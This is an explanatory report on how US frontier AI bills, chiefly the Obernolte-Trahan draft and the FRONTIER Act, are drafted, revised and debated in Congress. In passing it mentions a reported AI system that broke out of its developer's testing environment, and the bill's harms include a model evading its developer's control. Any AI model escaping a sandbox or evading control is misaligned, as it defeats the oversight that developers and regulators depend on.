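# How frontier AI bills move through the US Congress: drafting, consultation, revision and the obstacles to passage

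## What a frontier AI bill is and the steps it must pass

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that regulates how companies train, test and release the largest and most capable AI models. It doesn't cover everyday uses of AI, such as a bank screening loan applications or a pupil asking a chatbot for help with an essay. Other laws, many of them state laws, cover those uses. Members of the US Congress have proposed several frontier AI bills, but as of early December 2026 Congress has enacted none. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety statutes.

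The proposal that has drawn the most bipartisan work in the House of Representatives comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer who chairs the House Task Force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It exists in three versions:

- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (the June draft). A discussion draft has no bill number and no formal standing. The two wanted comment from experts and the public before they introduced anything, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*.
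- 23 July 2026: With four co-sponsors, two from each party, they introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (the July bill).
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act (the November outline). Ten days later the full text was still unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Which models, and which companies

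The July bill defines the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. It applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, if their training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, and a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run of that size.

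Legislators worry about what a model can do, and the number of calculations used to train it, known as compute, is only a proxy for that. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it rents the chips. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, so their results come late, and experts can disagree about how to read them. Compute also tracks ability to some degree, since the most expensive training runs have tended to produce the strongest models.

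Training compute is only a loose measure of ability, though. Better training methods can yield the same ability from fewer calculations, so a threshold fixed in statute becomes outdated. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations, in the House version of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust it every year, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Trahan's office says the July bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by rule, but mentions no power to lower them. On that description, a dangerous model trained with unusual efficiency would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

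The second filter is company size. Under the July bill, a "large" frontier developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both tests look back 36 months and include affiliates. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a rich company to avoid the rules by training its model in a small subsidiary. Developers in each tier have the duties of the tiers below plus some of their own. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to heavy research spending reaches the handful of companies at the frontier and leaves start-ups alone.

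The July bill counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on research and sold almost nothing would not qualify. A June 2026 policy framework from the AI company Anthropic would cover the same laboratory, because a developer would have to meet only one test. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework would apply to a developer of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

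The July bill also defines the harm narrowly. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring advice, however many applicants it harms.

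### What happens to state law

Because states already regulate frontier developers, the drafters of a federal bill must decide what happens to the state rules. When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption, and most of the dispute over the Obernolte-Trahan text is about how much state law the bill should preempt.

Utah's HB 286, for example, used the same 10^26 threshold and would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident to a state office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It died in the state senate. Suppose Utah had passed it and Congress then set a national deadline of 30 days. If the national deadline were a floor, developers would still have to report to Utah within 15 days. If it were a ceiling, Utah's rule would fall and the deadline would be 30 days everywhere. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy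 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the June draft in these terms, telling Roll Call (2026) that it would create "a federal ceiling" and keep state lawmakers from dealing with new harms.

Even without a preemption clause, the Constitution gives federal law priority over state law that conflicts with it, a rule known as conflict preemption. If Congress forbade developers to publish how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a state required them to publish it, no company could obey both laws, so the courts would set the state law aside. They may also set aside a state law that obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The two reporting deadlines do not create the first kind of conflict, because a company that reports on day 15 meets both. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers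 a 1 December panel at which Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Centre argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct disagreements to conflict preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, replied that differing state definitions and duties are costly, especially for small firms, and that companies need one standard for all 50 states.

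One common way drafters soften a ceiling is a savings clause, which lists the state laws that preemption leaves in force. The July bill's clause covers laws protecting minors, laws of general application, state rules on the use of AI, and states' own purchasing. HB 286 would have required safety plans for frontier models and child-protection plans for some large chatbots. If the July bill had been in force, it would probably have preempted the safety-plan requirement, but the child-protection requirement could arguably have survived.

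The other is a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. Preemption in the June draft would have lasted three years (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Without renewal, the states could then have legislated again.

### From draft to statute

Anyone can write a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. Anthropic, for example, wrote a draft in the autumn of 2026 and circulated it in Congress. Members usually take their proposals first to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn policy into statutory language. At this stage, only the sponsors can stop the bill. A House member introduces a bill by submitting the text electronically or placing it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, and the bill then receives a number.

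The Speaker then refers the bill, on the parliamentarian's advice, to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, and names one as primary. The July bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The Senate nearly always refers a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates in it.

Most bills get no further than committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones to consider. The chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, without holding a vote or giving a reason.

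If the chair does take up the bill, the committee may first hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups give short statements, submit longer written ones and answer members' questions. A bill can advance without a hearing. The main step is the markup, where committee members propose and vote on amendments, sometimes including a replacement for the whole text. The chair can also have the committee work from a new draft instead of the introduced bill. A subcommittee may do some of this work beforehand, but only the full committee can report a bill to the chamber, which takes a majority vote. A majority can therefore defeat a bill in committee, but this seldom happens because chairs rarely schedule a markup they expect to lose. A reported bill often comes with a written committee report that explains its provisions, lists the recorded votes and includes a cost estimate.

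A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills the House may consider, and many stay there until the Congress ends. Majority party leaders largely choose which bills reach the floor, so they can stop a bill by not scheduling it. They have two main ways to bring one up. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates the bill for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting to pass it. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes a special rule that sets the terms of debate and which amendments members may offer. The House votes on that rule and then on the bill, each by simple majority.

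The Senate majority leader has weaker tools. The Senate can take up a bill at once if no senator objects, but a senator can warn the leader that they will object, which is called a hold. The leader can still move to proceed, but senators can debate that motion, and later the bill itself, without limit. Ending debate usually takes 60 votes and several days. One senator can therefore force the Senate to spend days on a bill, and 41 can generally block it.

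Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. If it makes changes, the two may send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which must be approved by a majority of the committee's House members and a majority of its Senate members. Each chamber can reject the compromise but cannot amend it.

The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law without his signature, except in certain cases where Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Congress rarely does this, so sponsors must consider the President's view well before the bill reaches him. The whole process must finish within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced.

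Real bills often skip or reorder these steps. One example is a law on permits for energy and building projects from the same autumn, whose history Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, set out in *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Senate negotiators put their text into an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed. Senators filed more than 170 further amendments, could not agree on which to vote on, and adopted only the negotiators' own. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson considered the fast route before leaders chose a special rule that allowed no amendments, and the House passed the bill on 1 December. Negotiations had lasted the whole two-year Congress, but the final vote came only about two months after the first compromise text.

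### Where the text stands in December 2026

In early September, LegiScan's copy of the July bill's record, *US HB9925* (2026), listed only two actions, introduction and referral, both dated 23 July. Later that month, Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a package including the bill might be ready for a floor vote in December.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was by then reworking the bill and might go ahead without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. In the November elections, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers starting in January, while a Republican remained president. The lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), see opportunities for bipartisan laws but call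 their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

If Congress does not act before the new members take their seats in January, H.R. 9925 lapses and its sponsors must introduce a new bill, with a new number and referral. Butler, speaking at the 1 December panel, thought that no AI bill would become law within a year. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, was not confident at the panel that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI bill in that time, and he plans to bring his own bill back in the coming state session.

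## Writing the first text and publishing it as a discussion draft

A member's office usually begins with a policy aim that fits in a sentence, for example that developers should tell the government when they lose control of a model. A court could not enforce that sentence, so attorneys in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel ask the member's staff which companies must report, what counts as losing control, whom the companies must tell and how quickly, and what they pay if they fail to report. The attorneys then turn the answers into definitions, deadlines and penalties.

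The full text of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), spreads this one aim over several pages. Section 101 defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (including changing or stealing them), a failure of the measures meant to reduce a model's risks, or loss of control of the model. Section 111 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of violation, and the US Attorney General or any state attorney general who has opted in can sue to collect it.

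Counsel must also fit the new wording into existing statutes. Section 131 raises the maximum fine for mail fraud by striking "$1,000,000" from one section of the criminal code and inserting "$2,000,000", so readers need the existing law to follow the change.

When a bill has two lead sponsors, both staffs must agree on the wording, and each compromise can require another version. The published file is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on 2 June, two days before release, and the spaces for the bill's number, purpose and committees are still blank.

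Drafters often reuse text. According to *The Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods, the June draft incorporates multiple bipartisan AI bills. Three workforce provisions mention public comments or workshops under "section 101", but that section contains only definitions, and the comments and workshops are in section 241. Someone probably copied these provisions from a bill with different numbering and missed the cross-references. An error in the CAISI section could matter more. The section defines "foreign adversary" but then uses "foreign competitor" throughout, which would leave the Commerce Department to work out whose AI systems CAISI must evaluate. Sponsors can fix such errors in a discussion draft with one email to Counsel, but once the text is law, a correction may take a lawsuit or another act of Congress.

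### Whether to publish before introducing

Once sponsors have a text, they can circulate it privately, publish it as a discussion draft or introduce it at once.

A private draft is the easiest to change, because few people know what the sponsors have given up and opponents have no text to quote. Anthropic circulated a bill privately in Congress in the autumn of 2026. But sponsors who keep a draft private get little public credit and hear only from the people they choose to ask, so they can miss a problem that a state regulator or a small developer would have spotted quickly. Talks can also drag on without a public deadline.

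Private talks can also become known before the text is published, as Trahan's negotiations with Obernolte did, according to *A view from DC* from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the plan to preempt state law had already brought her significant pushback before the public could read the bill.

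Introducing a bill immediately gives it a number and a place in the official record under its sponsors' names, and other members can then co-sponsor it. But the sponsors can no longer edit the text themselves. Changing it requires an amendment or a new bill, and anyone can compare the versions line by line. A co-sponsor who accepted the old wording may dislike the new. Immediate introduction saves the weeks that a round of public comment would take, but the time saved matters little if the committee chair does not plan to take up the bill.

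With a discussion draft, sponsors can still remove a whole title without asking a committee, and they get press coverage and public credit well before any vote. But publishing a draft first takes time, and Obernolte and Trahan waited seven weeks between publication and introduction. It also gives opponents a text to attack. A group of House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft on the day of its release, in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026). Publication also reveals each side's concessions. Once Trahan had put her name to a three-year ban on some state laws, Republicans knew she would concede that much, and she could not easily offer less in the next round.

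A committee chair can get more out of a discussion draft because the chair can also call a hearing. Davidson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers move on Outdoors Act reauthorization* that Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, released a draft bill on a public-lands fund that same June, ahead of a hearing on the subject that Friday. Obernolte and Trahan belong to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee but, as IAPP noted, hold no leadership role on the committee, so neither could call a hearing. Formally introducing a bill would have gained them little, because they first needed enough support to persuade the people who set the agenda.

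Published endorsements are one form of such support. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the June draft, has used them for another discussion draft, the CERTAIN Act on federal permits. His office's *What They Are Saying* collects praise for the draft from groups including the construction union LIUNA and the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center.

### How Obernolte and Trahan reached a text

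The House set up a bipartisan AI Task Force on 20 February 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte co-chaired it and led the work on its final report, published that December. The law firm considers the June draft a continuation of legislation developed under the task force.

Obernolte took longer to find a partner for his preemption bill. He tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on before he persuaded Trahan, and the two then negotiated for months more, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan has written that she was motivated by the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. IAPP wrote that it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature acted on its own frontier bill. The two accounts are compatible, but the Illinois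 bill can explain at most the draft's timing. Negotiations were already well advanced by then, and Roll Call called the draft "long-expected".

The release also came days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios reported, so the sponsors had no assurance that the President would sign the mandatory duties in their draft into law.

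Obernolte and Trahan released the draft with Peters, Scott Franklin of Florida, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Erin Houchin of Indiana, making three members from each party. The draft's heading names only Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors. The other four members' statements, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), show different levels of commitment to the bill. Houchin, a Republican, said it "strikes the right balance" and attacked a patchwork of fifty state laws. Franklin, also a Republican, said he looked forward to introducing it. Subramanyam called for a bipartisan conversation. Peters called the draft "an encouraging first step" and wanted to hear from the people it would affect. A member who says that about a discussion draft can still withdraw support later with few consequences.

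Trahan's release, which the local news site InsideLowell reprinted, came with the full text, a section-by-section summary, an FAQ and an email address for comments. The two leads also wrote an opinion article for Bloomberg Law. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) quotes them as saying the draft "isn't a final product".

Rep. Lori Trahan's staff wrote her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* without Obernolte's office. Four of the six questions are about state law: which laws the draft would turn into national standards, which it would preempt, which it would leave alone, and whether the preemption would end. None is about the workforce title. Her office evidently expected the hardest questions to come from people who wanted to keep state laws.

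### What the four titles contain

Title I, on frontier governance, fills about a third of the draft. It classifies companies by revenue alone; the July bill later added a spending test. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer if they took in more than $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire government-licensed auditors. The title protects whistleblowers and would preempt state laws on model development for three years. It also raises penalties for some frauds and orders a study of federal pressure on AI companies to suppress lawful speech.

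Title II covers the workforce. An employer that must give notice of a mass layoff would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses due to it. The Labor Department would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations that AI may affect, and later publish a score for each forecast's accuracy. The title would also pay for school and college programs in AI.

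Title III, on cybersecurity, would extend until 2035 the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which helps companies share information about threats. Its other main provision would fund security work by volunteers and others who maintain widely used open-source software. Title IV would write into law a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, set up facilities for testing AI systems, and have the US form coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards.

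Most companies using AI would fall outside the frontier requirements, as McGuireWoods advised, but the layoff notice rules would apply to ordinary employers, and the whistleblower section would cover almost anyone who pays a worker.

### CAISI's role and funding

CAISI already exists, but only by decision of the executive branch. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, notes that Congress has not formally authorized it. Another secretary could therefore change its mission again or close it without a vote in Congress. Section 102 of the June draft would require the Commerce Secretary to establish CAISI within 60 days and appoint a director within three months after that.

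The section lists 27 duties for CAISI. Most are scientific or advisory, such as testing American and foreign AI systems and writing voluntary security guidelines. CAISI would also license the private auditors, review their findings and refer problems to the Attorney General, but it could not block a model's release on its own.

These two kinds of work can conflict. Companies that volunteer information want a promise that officials won't use it against them, and section 102 provides one. When a company gives CAISI information under the list of duties, no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the activity it concerns. But the same list includes reviewing audit results, and a large developer must send CAISI its own report after each audit. A developer facing a penalty could argue that the promise protects that report too. Limiting the promise to voluntary submissions would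 remove that argument.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this "an order of magnitude" above CAISI's current $15 million, though it is just under seven times as much. CAISI would get the money only if Congress provided it in a separate appropriations law, and Congress could provide less. Franklin said he was already working on extra money for CAISI in the 2027 appropriations. The draft would also let CAISI collect fees from auditors and large developers and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. The fees could not exceed the costs of its work under the law. To compete with AI companies for staff, the Secretary could pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary.

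The draft's timetable is tight. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, the Secretary could have waited until early March to establish CAISI and until early June to appoint its director. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors by 1 January 2028, so a director appointed in June would have had about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comment on them and approve the first auditors. CAISI's existing staff could have started this work earlier. The sections creating CAISI's legal mandate and the audits would have expired on 1 January 2030.

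### Where the summary differs from the text

The section-by-section summary that Obernolte and Trahan released with the draft is reasonably accurate for most sections, but not all.

| Subject | Sponsors' summary | Text of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after three years | Preemption only | Preemption, CAISI's mandate, transparency duties and audits |
| Incident reports due in 24 hours | Go to CAISI | Go to law enforcement |
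| Whistleblower protection | Binds AI companies | Binds almost any employer |
| Section 234, on a corps of science teachers | Included | Missing |
| Section 403, a progress report | Missing | Included |

The last two rows are probably leftovers from late editing. The expiry dates matter most. The states' loss of some of their power and the new federal safety duties both end on the same day, after three years, unless Congress renews them, but someone who read only the summary would think the federal duties continued. Of the main protections in Title I, only the one for whistleblowers has no end date.

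The difference over urgent incidents could also matter in practice. The 15-day duty to report to CAISI applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. Read literally, a developer must report the most dangerous kind of incident to the police or the FBI but does not have to tell CAISI, which has the technical staff to understand it. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, since the report goes to CAISI in their own summary.

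The text differs in a similar way from the answers from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which say that the Commerce Secretary could update "key statutory definitions" by rule. The text lets the Secretary set criteria for when a change to a model counts as substantial, but CAISI's director could only recommend that Congress change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers.

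### Partners and objections

Commentators disagreed about how broad the draft was. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) called the framework "nearly all-encompassing", while *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, from the Lexington Institute think tank, praised it as focused. Both descriptions fit, because the heaviest duties would fall on few companies, but the draft also covers layoffs, bank fraud and the liquid cooling of data centers.

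A broad bill helps its sponsors find partners. Members have a reason to support the whole package if it contains their own bill or a single title they care about. Trahan could point Democrats to the layoff notices, and Obernolte could offer Republicans the study of government pressure on speech. Outside Congress, a university that wants computing power for its researchers might lobby for the bill without having read its audit rules.

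The same breadth also creates more objections, because members vote on the package as a whole and may reject it over a single provision. It also brings in more committees. The June draft requires reports to three House committees (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology; and Education and Workforce), and its fraud provisions amend criminal law, which is under the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction. At least four chairs, each with other priorities, would therefore have had a say in the timing.

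According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Democrats' early concern was mainly the preemption of state laws, while Republicans feared that the changes could inhibit innovation. These objections were mostly not about the draft's breadth. The first was to the core of Title I, and the second probably was too, so more money for research or job forecasts would have done little to answer either. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House. In July the sponsors divided the package into separate bills.

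## Gathering and weighing outside comment

Obernolte and Trahan asked for comments on their June draft and got many. They introduced the July bill seven weeks after publishing the draft. A federal agency that proposes a regulation must generally take written comments, keep them in a public docket and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Members of Congress who publish a draft bill can adopt a comment, reject it or leave it unread without saying which, so the public has to work out from scattered evidence whether outsiders changed the text.

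### The channels and the records they leave

The official channel for comments was an email address in the sponsors' release. In the version InsideLowell reprinted, the sponsors gave no closing date and did not promise to publish the comments. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, does not cover Congress, so an outsider can read a comment only if the sender or the sponsors release it.

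Private meetings leave even less of a record, since House offices need not publish a log of them. A lobbyist, academic or constituent explains a problem to a member's staff and may hand over replacement wording. Much of the detailed drafting advice probably arrives this way, because a lawyer can explain in half an hour why a definition covers the wrong company, and the staff can ask questions.

Paid lobbyists must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 and file quarterly reports listing the client, the lobbyists, the sums involved, the bills or subjects, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the member or staffer they contacted, or say what the client wanted. Reports for April to June 2026 were due on 20 July, three days before the sponsors introduced the July bill. Those reports could show that a company had lobbied the House on the June draft,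 but not whether it had asked for stricter audits or for none.

Letters and advertisements are public when their authors want them to be. Lobbying reports leave out money spent on advertisements that urge the public to call Congress, but radio and television stations must keep public records of who bought airtime for advertisements about a national legislative issue and what they paid. That rule does not cover online advertisements, although some platforms keep their own archives.

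Testimony leaves the fullest record, since committees publish the written statements and usually a transcript with members' questions. But a committee chooses its witnesses, so most people with a view on a bill never testify.

### Who responded to the June draft

Opponents began objecting before a text was available. In May the watchdog group Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter warning that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law on deepfake pornography and other states' design codes for children's online safety. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and five partners launched a petition asking Trahan not to co-sponsor a ban on state AI laws. *Voters Warn Trahan* (MacKenzie) reported more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters at the launch.

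On 1 June, three days before the draft appeared, ARI began advertising in Trahan's district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* reports that the advertisements told constituents to call her and sign the petition. *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes two spots backed by a six-figure purchase. One shows footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations, then claims that "AI oligarchs" want to roll those rights back and that Trahan "is taking their side". The bill sponsors' file of the draft is timestamped the morning after the campaign began, so the advertisements can hardly have affected the June text. They may have made it politically riskier for Trahan to keep the same clause in the next version.

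The best-known response is a letter of 16 June from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) (2026) published. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort with ARI, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The signatories include Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier law, and Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed HB 286.

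The letter's only request is that Congress reject the three-year preemption. It argues that states need to respond quickly to new harms and that technology companies would use a broad preemption clause to challenge laws in court that the sponsors never meant to displace. It does not mention audits or CAISI. It also says that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. That is wrong for frontier safety laws, since Title I would have created federal duties on the same subject, but fair for topics such as training on copyrighted works, on which the draft imposed no equivalent duty.

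The letter's signers were split almost evenly between the parties, which made it hard to dismiss as a Democratic complaint. But the 203 signers were less than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Vermont had 28 of them, California, whose frontier law the draft would have displaced, had one, and Texas and Florida had none.

Two days later, more than 130 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject the whole bill in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories include the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate", but neither is likely to have joined as a body, and someone probably entered an employer's name in a sign-up form. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, signed both this letter and the lawmakers' letter. The exact total therefore matters less than the presence of large organizations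 such as the Service Employees International Union, the public workers' union AFSCME and Common Sense Media. The organizations also called some of the draft's proposals legitimate, including rulemaking on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general, and said that Congress should consider them without preemption.

One signatory, the Alliance for Secure AI, had sounded friendlier a few days earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026) that he appreciated the attempt and that doing without independent verification organizations (IVOs) was riskier than relying on them, but that states should continue to lead. A group with mixed views can only sign or decline to sign a letter that says "reject".

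Unions were blunter. The teachers' union AFT and the flight attendants' union replied "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, a statement they described as echoing the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. The AFL-CIO's technology institute had already helped lead an appeal for worker protections in federal AI law, the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. The unions still opposed the June draft despite its workforce title. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) pointed Congress to bipartisan bills already introduced by other members.

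Opposition in Congress came from both parties. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who co-chair a Democratic group called the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press. Lieu had co-chaired the House AI Task Force with Obernolte. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

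Trade groups mostly praised the draft and asked for changes to the duties it would place on their members. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, promised input on definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. NetChoice, whose members include large internet platforms, objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that it said could expose trade secrets. TechNet, a network of technology executives, stressed the need to avoid conflicting state rules. *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026), a statement from the Center for Data Innovation think tank, supported the draft's structure, including licensed auditors, but called for fixes to the details.

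The developers' positions are harder to track. Anthropic published a policy framework in June that shows what it wanted from a federal law. Other developers could leave public criticism to trade groups, which let companies oppose a safety duty without doing so under their own names.

| Date in 2026 | Respondent | Position | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | ARI and partners | Against | No preemption of state AI laws |
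| 4 June | House Democratic AI commission | Against | A different basis for talks |
| 4 June | BSA | Broadly for | Changes to definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting |
| 4 June | NetChoice | Broadly for | Lighter audits and less data sharing |
| Early June | AFL-CIO, AFT and flight attendants' union | Against | Reject the bill and write stronger rules |
| 5 June | Consumer Federation of America | Against | Move existing bipartisan bills instead |
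| By 14 June | Alliance for Secure AI | Mixed, later against | Keep the IVOs and let states lead |
| 16 June | 203 state lawmakers | Against the preemption | Reject the three-year preemption |
| 17 June | Massachusetts advocacy groups | Against the preemption | Reconsider the clause |
| 18 June | More than 130 organizations | Against | Reject the bill and set a federal floor |
| June | Anthropic | Own proposal | Cover developers by AI revenue or research spending |
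| June to July | Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI | Against as written | Narrower preemption, better whistleblower and audit clauses |
| 23 July | Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs | For the July bill | Government powers that apply earlier |

### Four tests of influence

Groups often claim credit when a bill changes in a way they asked for. Matching text, the timing of the change, the sponsors' statements and other possible explanations all help to check the claim, but none is conclusive on its own.

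If a comment proposes unusual wording and the next version of the bill contains it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A match on common phrases is weak evidence of influence, and two documents may share a source. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that some of the June draft's transparency provisions repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word. California's legislature therefore shaped the federal text without sending a comment. A group that had recommended the same language could cite the match as evidence of its influence even if its recommendation had no effect.

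Bullock's main request was for "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would displace state laws on catastrophic-risk auditing, transparency and incident reporting because the federal law would cover the same subjects. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarizes the July bill as preempting state laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. These are the three subjects Bullock named, but they are also the main subjects of the bill's own duties, so anyone narrowing the clause would probably have chosen them without his request. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan's office had already presented the draft as a way to turn three state frontier laws into national standards. Her staff may have narrowed the clause to fit that description.

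Timing can rule out some claims that a comment changed a bill. A comment cannot have caused a change the sponsors had already made, and it isn't needed to explain one that was already under way. Here timing rules out little, because nearly all the public responses came in June and the next text appeared in late July. Timing is more useful for judging the influence of events. In the release from Jay Obernolte's office on 23 July, the co-sponsor Erin Houchin justified the bill by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment, news that had emerged "just this week". That news can explain her statement, but it can hardly have shaped the main structure of the bill, which attorneys had to finish before that day.

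An earlier event is a more likely source of the July bill's emergency powers than the comment letters. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called the legal basis for this improvised and possibly questionable. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have wanted a proper legal basis for the next such decision.

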